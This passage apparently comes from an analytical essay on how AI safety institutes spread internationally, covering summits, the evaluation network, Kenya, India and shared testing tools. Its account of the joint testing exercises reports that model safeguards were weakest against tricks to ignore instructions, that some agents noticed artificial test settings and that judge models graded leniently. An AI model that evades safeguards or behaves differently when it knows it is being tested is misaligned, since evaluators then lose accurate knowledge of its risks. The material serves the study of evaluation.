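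Australia may have been following the founders as they were in 2024. CFG listed it among the governments that had joined the agreement on institutes at Seoul, when everyone still used the word "safety". If officials spent the next eighteen months turning that commitment into an institute, they may have kept the original name from habit, or because changing it would have looked like a retreat. Keeping the name would then be an example of anchoring, one of the mental shortcuts Weyland describes.

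The institute also had a local use. In December 2025 the Australian government decided to rely mainly on existing laws and regulators for AI instead of passing a general AI law. Regulators for medicines, consumer protection or online safety cannot each hire people who understand frontier models, so it makes sense for a central body to test models and advise the regulators. Australia would have this need even if Britain had never opened an institute, so the institute's name is better evidence of foreign influence than its existence.

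Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, argued that research on isomorphism is one-sided because it overlooks how institutions diverge. A study of the AI safety institutes that ended in late 2024 would have found a growing number of bodies with the same name and missed their later divergence. Two years later, most still lacked legal powers, but the two oldest had changed their names and had increasingly different missions, while Australia's new institute had a name like the one the British institute used in 2023.

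### Imitation as a default explanation

Researchers often see imitation where other processes may be at work. Mizruchi and Fein (1999), in *The Social Construction of Organizational Knowledge*, examined how articles in leading journals had used DiMaggio and Powell's theory. The original essay gave weight to coercive, normative and mimetic isomorphism, but later researchers concentrated on the mimetic kind and neglected the other two. They also showed that some findings presented as imitation could just as well have come from pressure or from shared professional standards. They linked this to a preference in American organisational research for explanations based on voluntary choice rather than power.

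The mistake is easy to make because researchers often measure imitation by the number of earlier adopters. If that number predicts new adoptions, they conclude that organisations copied one another. But a powerful government that pressed its allies one by one would produce the same pattern, and so would a profession whose members moved from one organisation to the next. Jordana and colleagues mostly avoided the error by claiming to have found channels of influence and leaving the motives open.

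Britain changed its institute's name three days after the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. Britain may have been anticipating what its most important partner in testing wanted. That would be closer to coercive isomorphism in DiMaggio and Powell's broad sense, even if nobody in Washington asked for a new name. Kyle's explanation, that the institute's most important work had always concerned security, is also plausible. If South Korea had then renamed its institute too, a researcher counting names would probably have recorded imitation, though both governments might have been responding to the United States.

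Japan's planning papers from late 2023 would be especially useful for telling these processes apart, since Japan was the first to follow the two founders. Officials imitating out of uncertainty would probably have admitted that they did not know how to test frontier models, and worked from the British and American announcements without seriously considering other designs. Requests from London or Washington would point to pressure. A design that came mainly from researchers who already worked with the British testers would point to shared professional norms. If officials wrote at length about how an institute would look to other G7 governments, they were more likely seeking status.

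Shared mistakes would be better evidence of imitation than shared strengths, because institutes are less likely to arrive at the same mistake independently. The British incident of July 2026, in which AI agents had access to the live internet without active monitoring, created an opportunity to look for such mistakes. Other institutes could check whether they had run agent tests in the same way, and why. If their staff had independently judged the arrangement safe, that would be a shared error of judgement. If they had adopted it because the British used it, that would be a form of imitation that changes in institutes' names could not reveal.

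## Summits, membership and pressure from other states

A government may also set up an institute because other governments expect it to. This pressure can work without threats, which makes it hard to observe.

### Pressure without force

Ministers invited to a summit have to choose who will go and what they will announce, so officials with no view on AI safety may need to form one within a couple of months. People at home can then cite a pledge made at the summit, as Pralle and colleagues did when they presented Germany's institute as fulfilling a commitment made in Seoul. A group of governments can also make having an institute a condition of membership. And a country that cannot test frontier models depends on those that can, so it has a reason to set up the kind of office its partners find easiest to deal with.

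A membership condition fits easily into the earlier calculation, in which a government adopts when the chance of success (p) times the yearly benefit (B) exceeds the yearly cost (C). Let M be the yearly value of belonging to the club, and r the share of that value that a government loses if it has no institute. It should then adopt when

p × B + r × M > C

For the official in the earlier example, an institute was not worth founding because the expected benefit was €45 million and the cost €75 million. Suppose membership is worth another €40 million (also an invented number). If the club admits only countries with institutes, r is 1, the total benefit is €85 million, and the official recommends founding one. If the club admits countries without institutes on the same terms, r is 0 and the official still advises against it, because the country can get the full value of membership, however large,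 without an institute.

### How UNESCO taught governments to manage science

The closest precedent comes from the 1960s, when many governments created bodies to coordinate national science policy. Finnemore (1993), in *International organizations as teachers of norms*, asked why. The usual explanation was that governments needed an office to direct research once their country had acquired scientists, laboratories or dangerous enemies. If so, they should have created one when they reached a certain level of need.

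Finnemore started from the definitions in UNESCO's directories of such bodies and looked at each country's circumstances when it created one, including the number of scientists in research jobs, research spending, income per head and military spending. She found no correlation between need and the pattern of adoption. Congo created a national research council in 1963, when it reported nine working research scientists and spent 0.11 per cent of its GDP on research. Cameroon followed in 1965 with eighty scientists. When she extended her count to 1980, the share of adopting states rose to 84.4 per cent.

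Finnemore concluded that UNESCO had taught governments to want science-policy bodies. UNESCO held regional conferences on science policy, published studies of individual countries, and completed or began missions to set up such bodies in 15 countries, including Kenya. In 1961, UNESCO official Yvan de Hemptinne proposed a national science council for Lebanon. After his superiors made him simplify the plan, he drafted a law, which UNESCO merged with a Lebanese commission's draft. UNESCO's director-general wrote that the project had "great value as an example". Nearly all the governments that drafted their own laws cited UNESCO's conferences as the prompt, and most followed the conferences' recommendations.

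Finnemore relied for this part of her account on UNESCO's own archives, which she acknowledges may exaggerate UNESCO's role at the expense of national governments. The lack of correlation with need is less open to this objection, but it cannot by itself show who did the persuading.

Most of the early adopters of AI safety institutes were rich countries with their own AI researchers, so need explains more of the spread than it did in Congo. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also has no known equivalent of de Hemptinne, who went to a capital with a draft law. Its members meet, sign statements and publish guidance, which is probably a much weaker form of teaching.

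### From Bletchley to Seoul

The first agreements between institutes were bilateral. In April 2024 the American and British governments signed a memorandum to cooperate closely. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, describes plans to develop tests together, try them on a publicly accessible model and exchange staff. The United States also began a dialogue with the EU's AI Office on evaluation tools, and Britain formed partnerships with Canada and France, as CSIS reported. The British and Canadian governments agreed to share computing resources for safety research some months before Canada's institute opened, so a country evidently didn't need a working institute to get a bilateral agreement.

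The Atlantic Council sees the multilateral agreement at Seoul as building on these bilateral ones. On 21 May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the British government published. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

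The signatories promised very little. They praised the "collective work to create or expand" publicly backed bodies for research, testing or guidance, and gave AI safety institutes as one example. They declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" and said their cooperation "may include" sharing information about models "as appropriate". In the broader Seoul Declaration, leaders supported efforts to create institutes, "research programmes and/or other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies". A government could have honoured all of this by funding some university research or pointing to an existing regulator.

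British ministers presented the spread of institutes as other countries following Britain's lead. In the UK Government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, Sunak said that "numerous countries followed suit" after Britain, and Donelan said other nations had followed a "call to arms". Both had an interest in claiming credit, so their remarks are poor evidence of why other countries acted.

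Signatories were more likely than other countries to found an institute. Seven of the eleven had already announced a body or did so that month. The other four were Australia, France, Germany and Italy, and three of them have since founded one. Of the 18 Bletchley countries that did not sign, only India has. There are 7,315 ways to pick four adopters from these 22 countries, and 73 of them include at least three of these four signatories. If signing and adoption were unrelated, a result this lopsided would occur about 1 per cent of the time. France is a doubtful case, because two of its state laboratories announced their evaluation programme in the same month as the summit. Without France, the figure is about 4 per cent.

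This does not show that signing had any effect. All four are rich countries that might have founded institutes anyway, and they may have taken part because they were interested in AI safety. Franzese and Hays describe this selection problem. Australia also waited 18 months to announce an institute and Germany waited two years, which suggests that a pledge exerts only mild pressure.

### The Network and its new name

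The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced the Network at Seoul, and the American government strongly influenced who joined. Italy and Germany were potential members because they had signed the Statement of Intent, but in September 2024 Raimondo and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, confirmed that the last place would go to Kenya, which had not signed. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) noted that Germany and Italy would take part only through the EU.

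The network's members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* (2024) lists four areas of work: safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of more countries. Governments and foundations also committed more than $11 million to research on the risks of AI-generated content.

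By July 2026 the Network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name without "safety" or "institutes". Dropping "safety" suited the United States, which had already removed the word from its own institute's name, but that does not show that the United States asked for the change. The new name was also more accurate without "institutes", because some members had no institute when they joined. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an article by Britain's AISI, still describes the Network as bringing together institutes in ten places, including Kenya.

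### Members without institutes, and institutes without membership

The Network had the same ten members in July 2026 as in November 2024. The table compares three members with three governments outside the Network.

| Country | Signed the Statement of Intent | Own body in November 2024 | Network member | Own body by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes | Evaluation centre | Yes | Yes |
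| Kenya | No | No | Yes | Proposed |
| Germany | Yes | No | Only through the EU | Nucleus |
| Italy | Yes | No | Only through the EU | None known |
| India | No | No | No | Yes |

Joining did not require an institute. Australia and Kenya became founding members without one, and Kenya was still a member 20 months later. In the calculation above, r was close to 0.

President William Ruto had appointed Philip Thigo as Kenya's special envoy on technology in March 2024, and Thigo represented the country in San Francisco. In August 2025, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found that still no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute or office. Kenya had published a national AI strategy in March 2025. *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, summarises the strategy's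 plans for governance as a policy, a law and a flexible regime for trying out rules. The summary does not mention a testing body.

Techpoint Africa reports that the Kenyan government's draft AI policy of 2026 proposes a Kenya AI Safety Institute, an independent technical centre that would test and red-team models and track incidents. The public could comment on the draft from 21 July to 4 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy opened consultation* (2026). The proposed institute has the same name as the one Britain set up in 2023, although the Network had dropped both "safety" and "institutes" from its own name by the time Kenya's draft appeared.

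Kenya joined the Network first and planned an institute afterwards. In 2024, CSIS took the inclusion of France, Kenya and Australia as a sign that more institutes were coming. The order suggests how membership might put pressure on a country to create an institute even if having one isn't a condition of entry. An envoy who keeps meeting the heads of other countries' institutes has a good reason to ask for one at home. But the Kenyan government was also writing an AI bill and a general AI policy in 2026, and it might have included a testing body anyway. Early drafts of the policy would help show whether membership influenced the plan, especially if they explained the institute by reference to the Network.

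Italy signed at Seoul but is the only G7 member with no known institute. It has lost little by this, since it still takes part through the EU and has faced no visible penalty. Pledges and peer pressure therefore do not seem to be enough to produce an institute.

India, by contrast, announced an institute but was still not a member of the Network in July 2026. Its ministers had signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), a separate document with a much longer list of countries, including Kenya and Italy. India announced its institute in January 2025, after the Network had chosen its founding members. It may have chosen to stay out, or the members may not have asked it to join. Either way, India probably had reasons other than membership for building an institute. Germany was not a member in July 2026 either, but that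 means much less because its institute did not formally start until the end of August.

### Little sign of coercion

If any government coerced others, in the narrow sense of using leverage over them, it was most likely the United States. It chaired the Network and took the lead in choosing members. At the launch it also set aside $3.8 million in aid, through USAID, for work on safe AI in partner countries, but the announcement did not make the money conditional on founding an institute.

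The order of adoption also counts against coercion by powerful governments, which should have made the most dependent countries act first. The United States and Japan were among the earliest adopters, while Kenya was still consulting the public on its proposal in 2026. The United States had closed USAID by then, so USAID money can hardly explain the proposal.

DiMaggio and Powell's broad idea of coercive isomorphism, which includes the informal expectations of partners, explains Australia's decision better than a narrower idea of coercion. Australia belonged to a network of AI safety institutes for a year before it announced its own, and its government may have found that awkward. Its regulators also needed technical advice on frontier models. The two explanations are compatible, and cabinet papers would be the best way to find out how much each mattered.

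### What governments might compete for

Governments may also have founded institutes to compete for AI companies, influence over standards, or early access to models.

There is little evidence that institutes attract companies. Britain hoped to become a hub for safety research, and the first director of South Korea's institute said it would help Korean companies compete. But the British institute moved towards the industry by also opening an office in San Francisco, to be nearer to skilled researchers. A country can also form ties with a company without having an institute, as Kenya did. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that Kenya and Anthropic had agreed to cooperate on responsible AI and research, days after the company named Kenya in a threat report.

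Companies have also appealed to rivalry between countries. In October 2024, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed a letter asking Congress to authorize the American institute by statute. According to CSIS, they noted that other nations were establishing their own institutes and called NIST's work essential to American leadership. The signatories evidently thought this would persuade legislators. But they were arguing for keeping an institute that already existed, and American companies had their own reasons to prefer domestic testers.

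The evidence for influence over standards is better, at least for the United States. CSIS urged the American government to use the Network to shape safety practices that would mostly affect American companies. The EU's AI Office had to produce codes of practice for developers of frontier models by May 2025, and CSIS thought it might draw on the Network's work. American officials who took part in that work could therefore influence rules that the United States had no vote on. The American government also said at the launch that it wanted to avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". Under such a patchwork, a company might have to pass a different safety test in each country.

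This motive explains much better why the United States wanted a network than why it wanted an institute, which it had announced six months earlier. It is also unclear how far the motive applies to smaller countries. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reports that Kenya is working on a declaration on AI safety with Britain, Australia and others, as part of an effort to put itself at the centre of global discussions. Kenya may want to influence the rules or simply to be seen taking part.

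Rivalry among African governments would be easier to recognise, because it should have led Kenya's neighbours to respond to Kenya's membership. Opoku's *What Kenya gets right on AI governance* called the country's approach "deliberate, strategic positioning" and a model for the rest of the continent. But nine months after Kenya joined, Segun and colleagues found no AI safety institute anywhere in Africa, including Kenya, so its neighbours had little to match.

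Early access to models benefits the institutes that have it. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was working with the American institute on early access to its next model. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, said that all the leading developers had committed to work with it on testing. These arrangements were with one institute, and the Seoul Statement did not oblige anyone to extend them to other members. Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States to take part in the release of Claude Mythos, which suggests that such arrangements have not spread far. Governments that founded institutes to see new models early have probably been disappointed so far.

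### What a seat is worth

A critic could say that the Network rewards appearances, since Kenya gained a place beside the United States and Japan without testing a single model. Kenya's state broadcaster, KBC, described the other members as "a prestigious group of nations", and Thigo wrote that he was privileged to lead Kenya there. The other members also benefited, because their mission statement had stressed cultural and linguistic diversity and the interests of countries "at all stages of development", which would have been awkward without an African member.

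The usual reply is that small countries need the Network most. Without it, each government would have to work out how to test a model alone, and CSIS argues that members can save time and money by dividing up the research. The OECD essay suggests that richer countries could lend experts to countries that cannot afford to develop their own tools, or share tools with them. Segun and colleagues list needs that an American or British tester might overlook, such as tests in more than 25 African languages and early warning of AI-related harm. Kenya would have a better chance of getting these onto the agenda from inside the Network.

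However, much of what the Network produces is available to everyone. In July 2026 it completed its first guide to good practice, which explains how to choose a test, make results comparable, and keep adjusting the method until a model performs as well as it can. Testers in India, Italy or Nigeria can use the guide as easily as those in Kenya. Membership adds only what the members do not publish, and the most valuable of this material is also the hardest to share, because detailed results may contain a company's secrets or help someone build a weapon. In an article for the Network, Canada's institute recommended openness in general but advised evaluators to withhold sensitive details of tests on cyberattacks and weapons.

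The reply is therefore right about the needs of smaller countries, but it probably exaggerates what membership does for them. The critic is also wrong to say that the Network rewarded Kenya for setting up an empty institute, because Kenya had not set up any institute. The Network admitted Kenya because it sent a capable envoy and agreed to cooperate, which is a reasonable basis for admitting a country to a discussion.

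The criticism would be stronger if Kenya now opened an institute that could not test anything. De Hemptinne's draft law for Lebanon reserved at least 1 per cent of the state's budget for the new science council. A guaranteed budget in Kenya's final policy, even a far smaller one, would be much better evidence than the chosen name that the government wants the testing.

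## Shared experts, tools and testing methods

Institutes can also become alike because they hire the same kind of people, a process called normative isomorphism. People who test AI models train at similar universities or work for the same few employers, where they learn what a good test looks like. They stay in touch through conferences and joint papers, so their ideas of good practice remain similar. A new institute has to recruit from this small group, and its recruits test models the way they already know and hire others who do the same. DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to become more alike the more they hired on academic credentials and the more their managers took part in professional associations.

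This can happen even if a government neither admires Britain nor fears being left out. But staff who change jobs can take a scoring method with them far more easily than a legal mandate. Institutes that share experts should therefore resemble one another more in how they test than in their powers or host organisations.

### Experts, contractors and think tanks

The first two institutes hired senior researchers who had worked together at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving joined the British institute and Paul Christiano joined the American one. In 2018 they and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, published a paper on having AI systems debate each other so that people could judge their answers.

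Staff have also left institutes and taken their experience elsewhere. J.J. Allaire led the development of the British institute's testing software and later founded Meridian Labs. Reich left the American institute and wrote about what such institutes are for. These are only a few careers, and none led from one institute to another. A count of moves between institutes would be the best evidence for this channel, but none seems to have been published.

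Governments can also get the same expertise by contract. In February 2026 the EU's AI Office chose SecureBio, which studies biological threats, to develop tests of AI's biological dangers. SecureBio (2026) says the American centre had already contracted it for similar work. SecureBio will build its existing Virology Capabilities Test into the European system. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) adds that the wider group of contractors, which includes the research organisations GovAI and SaferAI, will help produce the office's risk models and thresholds. A regulator in Brussels and a voluntary tester in Washington may therefore measure biological risk in much the same way, although neither copied the other.

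Think tanks have spread the design of the institutes more than their methods. Araujo and colleagues gave officials a short description of a "first wave" of institutes, which made the model seem more uniform than it was. CFG listed each institute's tasks side by side, in a form that a ministry could choose from. Kira lobbied for a German institute without regulatory powers 15 months before the government decided to create one. This timing is weak evidence that Kira influenced the decision, because a ministry that wanted companies to cooperate could have reached the same design alone. A ministry draft that borrowed Kira's reasoning or wording would be much stronger evidence.

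### Inspect

To test a model, an institute needs software that gives the model its tasks, runs any tools it may use, records what it does and scores the result. Britain released its own version, Inspect, on 10 May 2024, and anyone may use or change it for free. In the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), the British institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said he hoped Inspect would be "a building block for AI Safety Institutes". Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said it cemented Britain's position as the world leader in the field.

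The release was therefore both useful in practice and good for the institute's standing. Allaire (2024) explicitly connected the two in *UK AI Safety Institute's Inspect Testing Platform*, arguing that open code would let outsiders check the institute's methods, which would build trust, and would help the institute influence the standards that others followed.

Inspect has spread beyond government. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports on two groups that evaluate frontier models. Apollo Research gave up its own software after a three-month trial, and METR built its platform on top of Inspect. Other government institutions also use Inspect, though UK AISI does not name them. The software comes with more than 200 ready-made tests.

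The playbook, released in June 2026, covers the parts of a testing operation that the software does not, including isolating untrusted code, logging calls to companies' models, and running the largest open models on a supercomputer. UK AISI offers it to organisations "building their own AISI". It came out ten days after Germany decided to create an institute, and UK AISI lists a joint statement with Germany later that month. There is no public sign yet that the Germans have used it, but it would save them a good deal of work.

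With these tools, a handful of engineers could probably run established tests within weeks. But many of the ready-made tests are public, so a company can run them as easily as a government can, and the answers may be in a model's training data. Inspect also doesn't provide an institute with access to unreleased models or with staff who can interpret a worrying result.

### Three joint exercises

Members of the Network ran three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, mainly to compare their methods.

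| Exercise | Participants | Models | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, and a multilingual test in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick the model, in ten languages |
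| July 2025 | The same nine | Two unnamed models as agents, two as judges; two more for hacking | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; 119 hacking tasks |

In the first exercise, three institutes gave the same model the same mathematics problems and got different scores. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports scores of 89.9 per cent for Singapore, 94.8 for Britain and 96.4 for the United States. The teams exchanged code, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to how their software picked out the final answer and to limits on how much the model could write. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

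On the reading comprehension test, scores ranged from 73.3 for Britain to 82.7 for the United States, which had spent more time refining its instructions to the model. Neither score was a mistake, so the teams published both and discussed the trade-offs. They had knowingly used old tests that were too easy for the model, and they learned nothing from the exercise about dangerous abilities. But if two institutes each test a different model and the scores differ by five points, the difference may come from how the institutes ran the tests.

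The second exercise dealt with languages, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts, Singapore ran the tests, and people at each institute judged the answers in languages they knew. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, though within about 10 to 15 per cent. They were weakest against attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions.

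Some findings would have been very hard for an English-speaking tester to make. In Cantonese, Malay, Telugu and a few other languages, models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions anyway. In French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi, they tended to avoid a blunt refusal, which would have seemed rude. The evidence is thin, since most results came from a single run and few people checked each language. Some translated prompts also kept English names, which made the prompts less natural.

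The third exercise tested agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private data, in which two models worked through 156 tasks in each language, using simulated tools. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the agents behaved acceptably in about 46 and 23 per cent of cases on average. The failures include incompetence as well as dangerous behaviour, because on harmless requests that needed careful handling, an agent that could not work its tools also failed. Some agents detected that the setting was artificial, and errors in translating the tools' code broke some of the tools.

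Two other models graded the agents, and human graders checked their work. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the two models' grades differed from the human graders' in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, and were too lenient in most languages. In one task, a user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and both models classed the request as harmless.

Britain led the hacking tests. The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran them with Inspect, using an American version of the harder set of tasks and a British statistical method. They changed one setting at a time and found that few mattered. Doubling the amount of text a model could process on each task, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), produced almost no extra successes. Running each task ten times gave hardly more certainty than running it five times. More randomness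 in the output made one model worse and left the other unaffected. The choice of tasks mattered most, since both models did far worse on the professional-level set. Faults in the test computers affected between 13 and 40 per cent of the failed tasks, so the models may have been more capable than they appeared.

Kenya took part in the second and third exercises although it had no institute. Its team wrote ten fraud tasks, judged answers in Kiswahili and helped analyse the hacking results. This work was modest compared with Britain's, but it gave Kenya practice in testing that it could not have gained by signing statements.

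South Korea and Singapore then tested for data leaks again, this time on their own. They gave agents 11 everyday scenarios, such as handling refunds or setting up accounts for new employees, and each country ran every scenario ten times with three models. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that the best model did everything correctly and safely in about 40 per cent of Singapore's runs but only 8 per cent of South Korea's. The three models ranked in the same order in both countries. The gap arose because the two institutes, although they had planned the tests together, set up the exercise and the software around the models differently.

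### From consensus to guidance

The Network met in San Diego in December 2025 to work out what its members agreed on. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists eight points. Testers should:

- decide beforehand what an evaluation is for;
- report their methods so that others can repeat the work;
- fit the set-up to the purpose, such as finding a model's best performance or its everyday performance;
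- check the quality of the results, for instance by reading transcripts;
- describe each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- state the uncertainty and make tests realistic;
- consider different languages and cultures.

Most of this is standard, uncontroversial scientific practice. The members left harder questions open, including what to test first when money is short, how much to publish, and whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm. They also left open how to test a whole application instead of the model inside it. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) later argued that this deserved more attention, because people use applications.

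NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the Network's first guide to good practice, turned some of the agreed points into instructions for outside evaluators. One of its most useful rules is to tune prompts on one set of questions and report the score on another. Testers often try several prompts to get the best out of a model, and if they report the score on the questions they used for tuning, it will be too high. With 100 questions, a tester might use 5 to explore, 70 to tune the prompts and 25 for the reported result, without looking at those 25 beforehand.

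The guide covers automated tests of what models can do, in which software grades the answers. It leaves out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people do harm, and tests of how models tend to behave. Governments founded the institutes largely to study dangers that call for the omitted methods. The members therefore agree most firmly on the easiest kind of testing, although AISI reports that they intend to give agents particular attention next.

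The guide also builds on an American draft, from NIST, so the members did not write it from scratch. CAISI (2026), the renamed American centre, said that the San Diego consensus reflected many of its own efforts and that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". The guide's American origin doesn't make its advice wrong.

### More alike in methods than in powers

The third exercise is the best evidence for normative isomorphism. The EU's AI Office and the British institute ran the same hacking tasks in the same software, even though only the AI Office is a regulator, so a common mandate can't explain why their methods match.

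Name changes have also had little effect on this work. The American centre, CAISI, hosted the San Diego meeting six months after "safety" was dropped from its name. It has also tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with the British institute. A theory of shared professional standards predicts that testers will carry on like this when ministers rename their employers.

However, this channel is a much better explanation of how institutes became alike than of why governments founded them. Seven of the ten governments that followed Britain had announced a body before the first joint exercise. Australia is a possible exception. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) credits researchers from Data61, part of the national science agency, with work on the second exercise. Australia also helped run the hacking tests in July 2025,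 four months before its government announced an institute. It therefore had people trained in the common methods before it had an institute. These researchers may have argued for one, or their expertise may have made the idea seem more practical to the government. Any advice they gave ministers in 2025 would help to show which.

### Shared ability and shared blind spots

Common tools make each institute more capable, but they can also cause every institute to miss the same danger. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and n institutes test for it. Let c be the chance that a flaw in the shared method hides the ability from all of them, and m the chance that an institute misses it through some mistake of its own. If those mistakes are independent, then

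P(all miss it) = c + (1 − c) × mⁿ

With invented values of 10 per cent for c and 20 per cent for m, three institutes all miss the ability about 11 per cent of the time. Ten do hardly better, because the figure cannot fall below 10 per cent however many institutes there are. If each institute instead builds its own, weaker method and misses the ability half the time, three institutes all miss it 12.5 per cent of the time, slightly more often than with the shared method. Four all miss it about 6 per cent of the time, and ten only 0.1 per cent.

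Sharing therefore makes sense while there are few institutes and each is inexperienced, but it makes less sense as they multiply and improve. In the first exercise, for example, the teams looked for errors only because their mathematics scores disagreed. If all three had used Singapore's original settings, they would probably have got similar scores that were too low, and would have had much less reason to look. Singapore's own testing software, Moonshot, is valuable partly because it differs from Inspect. The Network's guide recommends both, but two programs that run the same public questions will share any flaw in those questions.

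A shared method can also draw attention away from local dangers. NAAIMES warns that automation favours whatever a machine can easily score. A multiple-choice chemistry test is simple to run in every country, but someone has to write a test for a fraud that depends on local banking habits, and perhaps grade it by hand. An institute with five staff would be tempted to run the chemistry test and postpone the fraud test. The joint exercises partly corrected this through Kenya's fraud tasks and the work on languages, but most of the tasks came from existing public collections, which the participants translated from English.

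### Scientific progress or conformity

AI safety institutes may use similar testing methods because those methods work, in which case a theory of conformity isn't needed to explain the similarity. Laboratories in many countries measure lead in drinking water in similar ways for the same reason. If AI testers are also finding out what works, their methods should converge, and an institute that insisted on its own would be worse at its job.

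Some of the record supports this. Singapore changed its mathematics score because the teams found the cause of an error, which would have been an error even if nobody else had tested the model. The teams did not force agreement on reading comprehension, where they had no such reason to change a score. Because the judge models did badly in the third exercise, South Korea and Singapore replaced broad questions about safety with narrow factual ones, such as whether an email had disclosed a password.

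Other shared practices have less support. NAAIMES calls its proportions for splitting the questions a rule of thumb. They are sensible, but if every institute adopts them, that will show only that they all used the same guide. A shared convention can still be useful because it makes results easier to compare, but comparable results are much easier to achieve than accurate ones.

Separating scientific progress from conformity would require tests with a known answer. Researchers could train an open model to have a hidden ability, measure the ability's strength, and give the model to several institutes without telling them about the ability. Half would follow the Network's guide and half would use their own methods. The guide would represent progress if the institutes using it produced more accurate estimates than the others, but conformity if their estimates were only closer to one another.

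The institutes' reactions to a failed method would also be informative. Suppose a small institute published good evidence that a common test no longer worked, perhaps because models had learned to recognise it. Testers who cared mainly about accuracy would drop the test within months, regardless of who found the fault. If testers instead waited for Britain or the United States to drop it first, their professional standards would depend more on an institute's rank than on evidence.

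## How countries altered the British model

Institutes that score a hacking test in the same way can still be very different organisations. The British institute suited Britain because the country had no general AI law, and so no agency enforcing one whose work a testing body without legal powers might take. The government also had a taskforce it could turn into the institute, and companies had already promised access to their models. Governments without these advantages could not simply copy the institute, and several did not try.

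Borrowed institutions often change because countries' laws differ. If a country's regulators can already demand information from AI companies, an institute that has to ask for it adds less, and someone must decide what information the two may share. Existing agencies also matter, since a country with a good measurement laboratory can get testers sooner by using the laboratory's staff than by hiring new people. Priorities differ too, and a country with no leading AI company and dozens of languages may care more about whether a health chatbot works in Telugu than about an unreleased American model.

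Dolowitz and Marsh thought that transfer could fail when the borrower ignored such differences, so a government that changed the British model may have thought about what its own institute should do. But it may also have wanted the label and attached it to whatever it already had. India, France, the EU and China all relied heavily on existing organisations, which is consistent with both explanations. The features they kept are better evidence of what they wanted. A government that wanted testing would probably have kept it, whatever it called the body, while one that wanted the label would probably have kept the name and the foreign meetings and dropped whatever was expensive.

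### India

Indian experts debated the idea of a safety institute for months before the government announced one. Mohanty and Bharadwaj argued in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (June 2024) that an institute would keep India in the international talks, including the next summit in France. They also expected companies to support it, because national expertise in testing could help counteract burdensome regulation.

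Chaudhuri (2024), in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, reported that some people in industry and government feared another bureaucracy, or wondered whether India was considering an institute only because the "West" wanted one. Much of this scepticism came from seeing the existing institutes as rule-making bodies, which the British institute, at least, was not.

In an essay, Chaudhuri asked why India needed to follow any foreign model. Chaudhuri suggested a hub linked to existing groups, perhaps at a leading technology university, where Indian and foreign researchers could work on AI for farming, water or health, and said it did not have to be called an institute. The government chose a similar structure but kept the British name.

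Some of the work had begun before the institute existed. In December 2024 a member of parliament asked whether the institute would advise rather than regulate. The junior minister's written answer, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (MeitY, 2024), did not address this directly. It described a consultation on the institute's form and listed eight projects the IT ministry had already selected under the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme. One team was studying how to make a model forget some of its training data, another was working on bias in health care, and a third was building a toolkit for auditing algorithms.

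The government announced the institute a month later. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), universities and companies would join a central hub and take up projects under the same part of the programme. In May 2025 IndiaAI invited organisations to apply as partners. Each partner would set up a "cell", and the institute would divide the work among the cells. The cells would develop Indian tools and benchmarks, write guidelines, train people and prepare the country for the next generation of AI. The stated aim was AI safety research relevant to the developing world.

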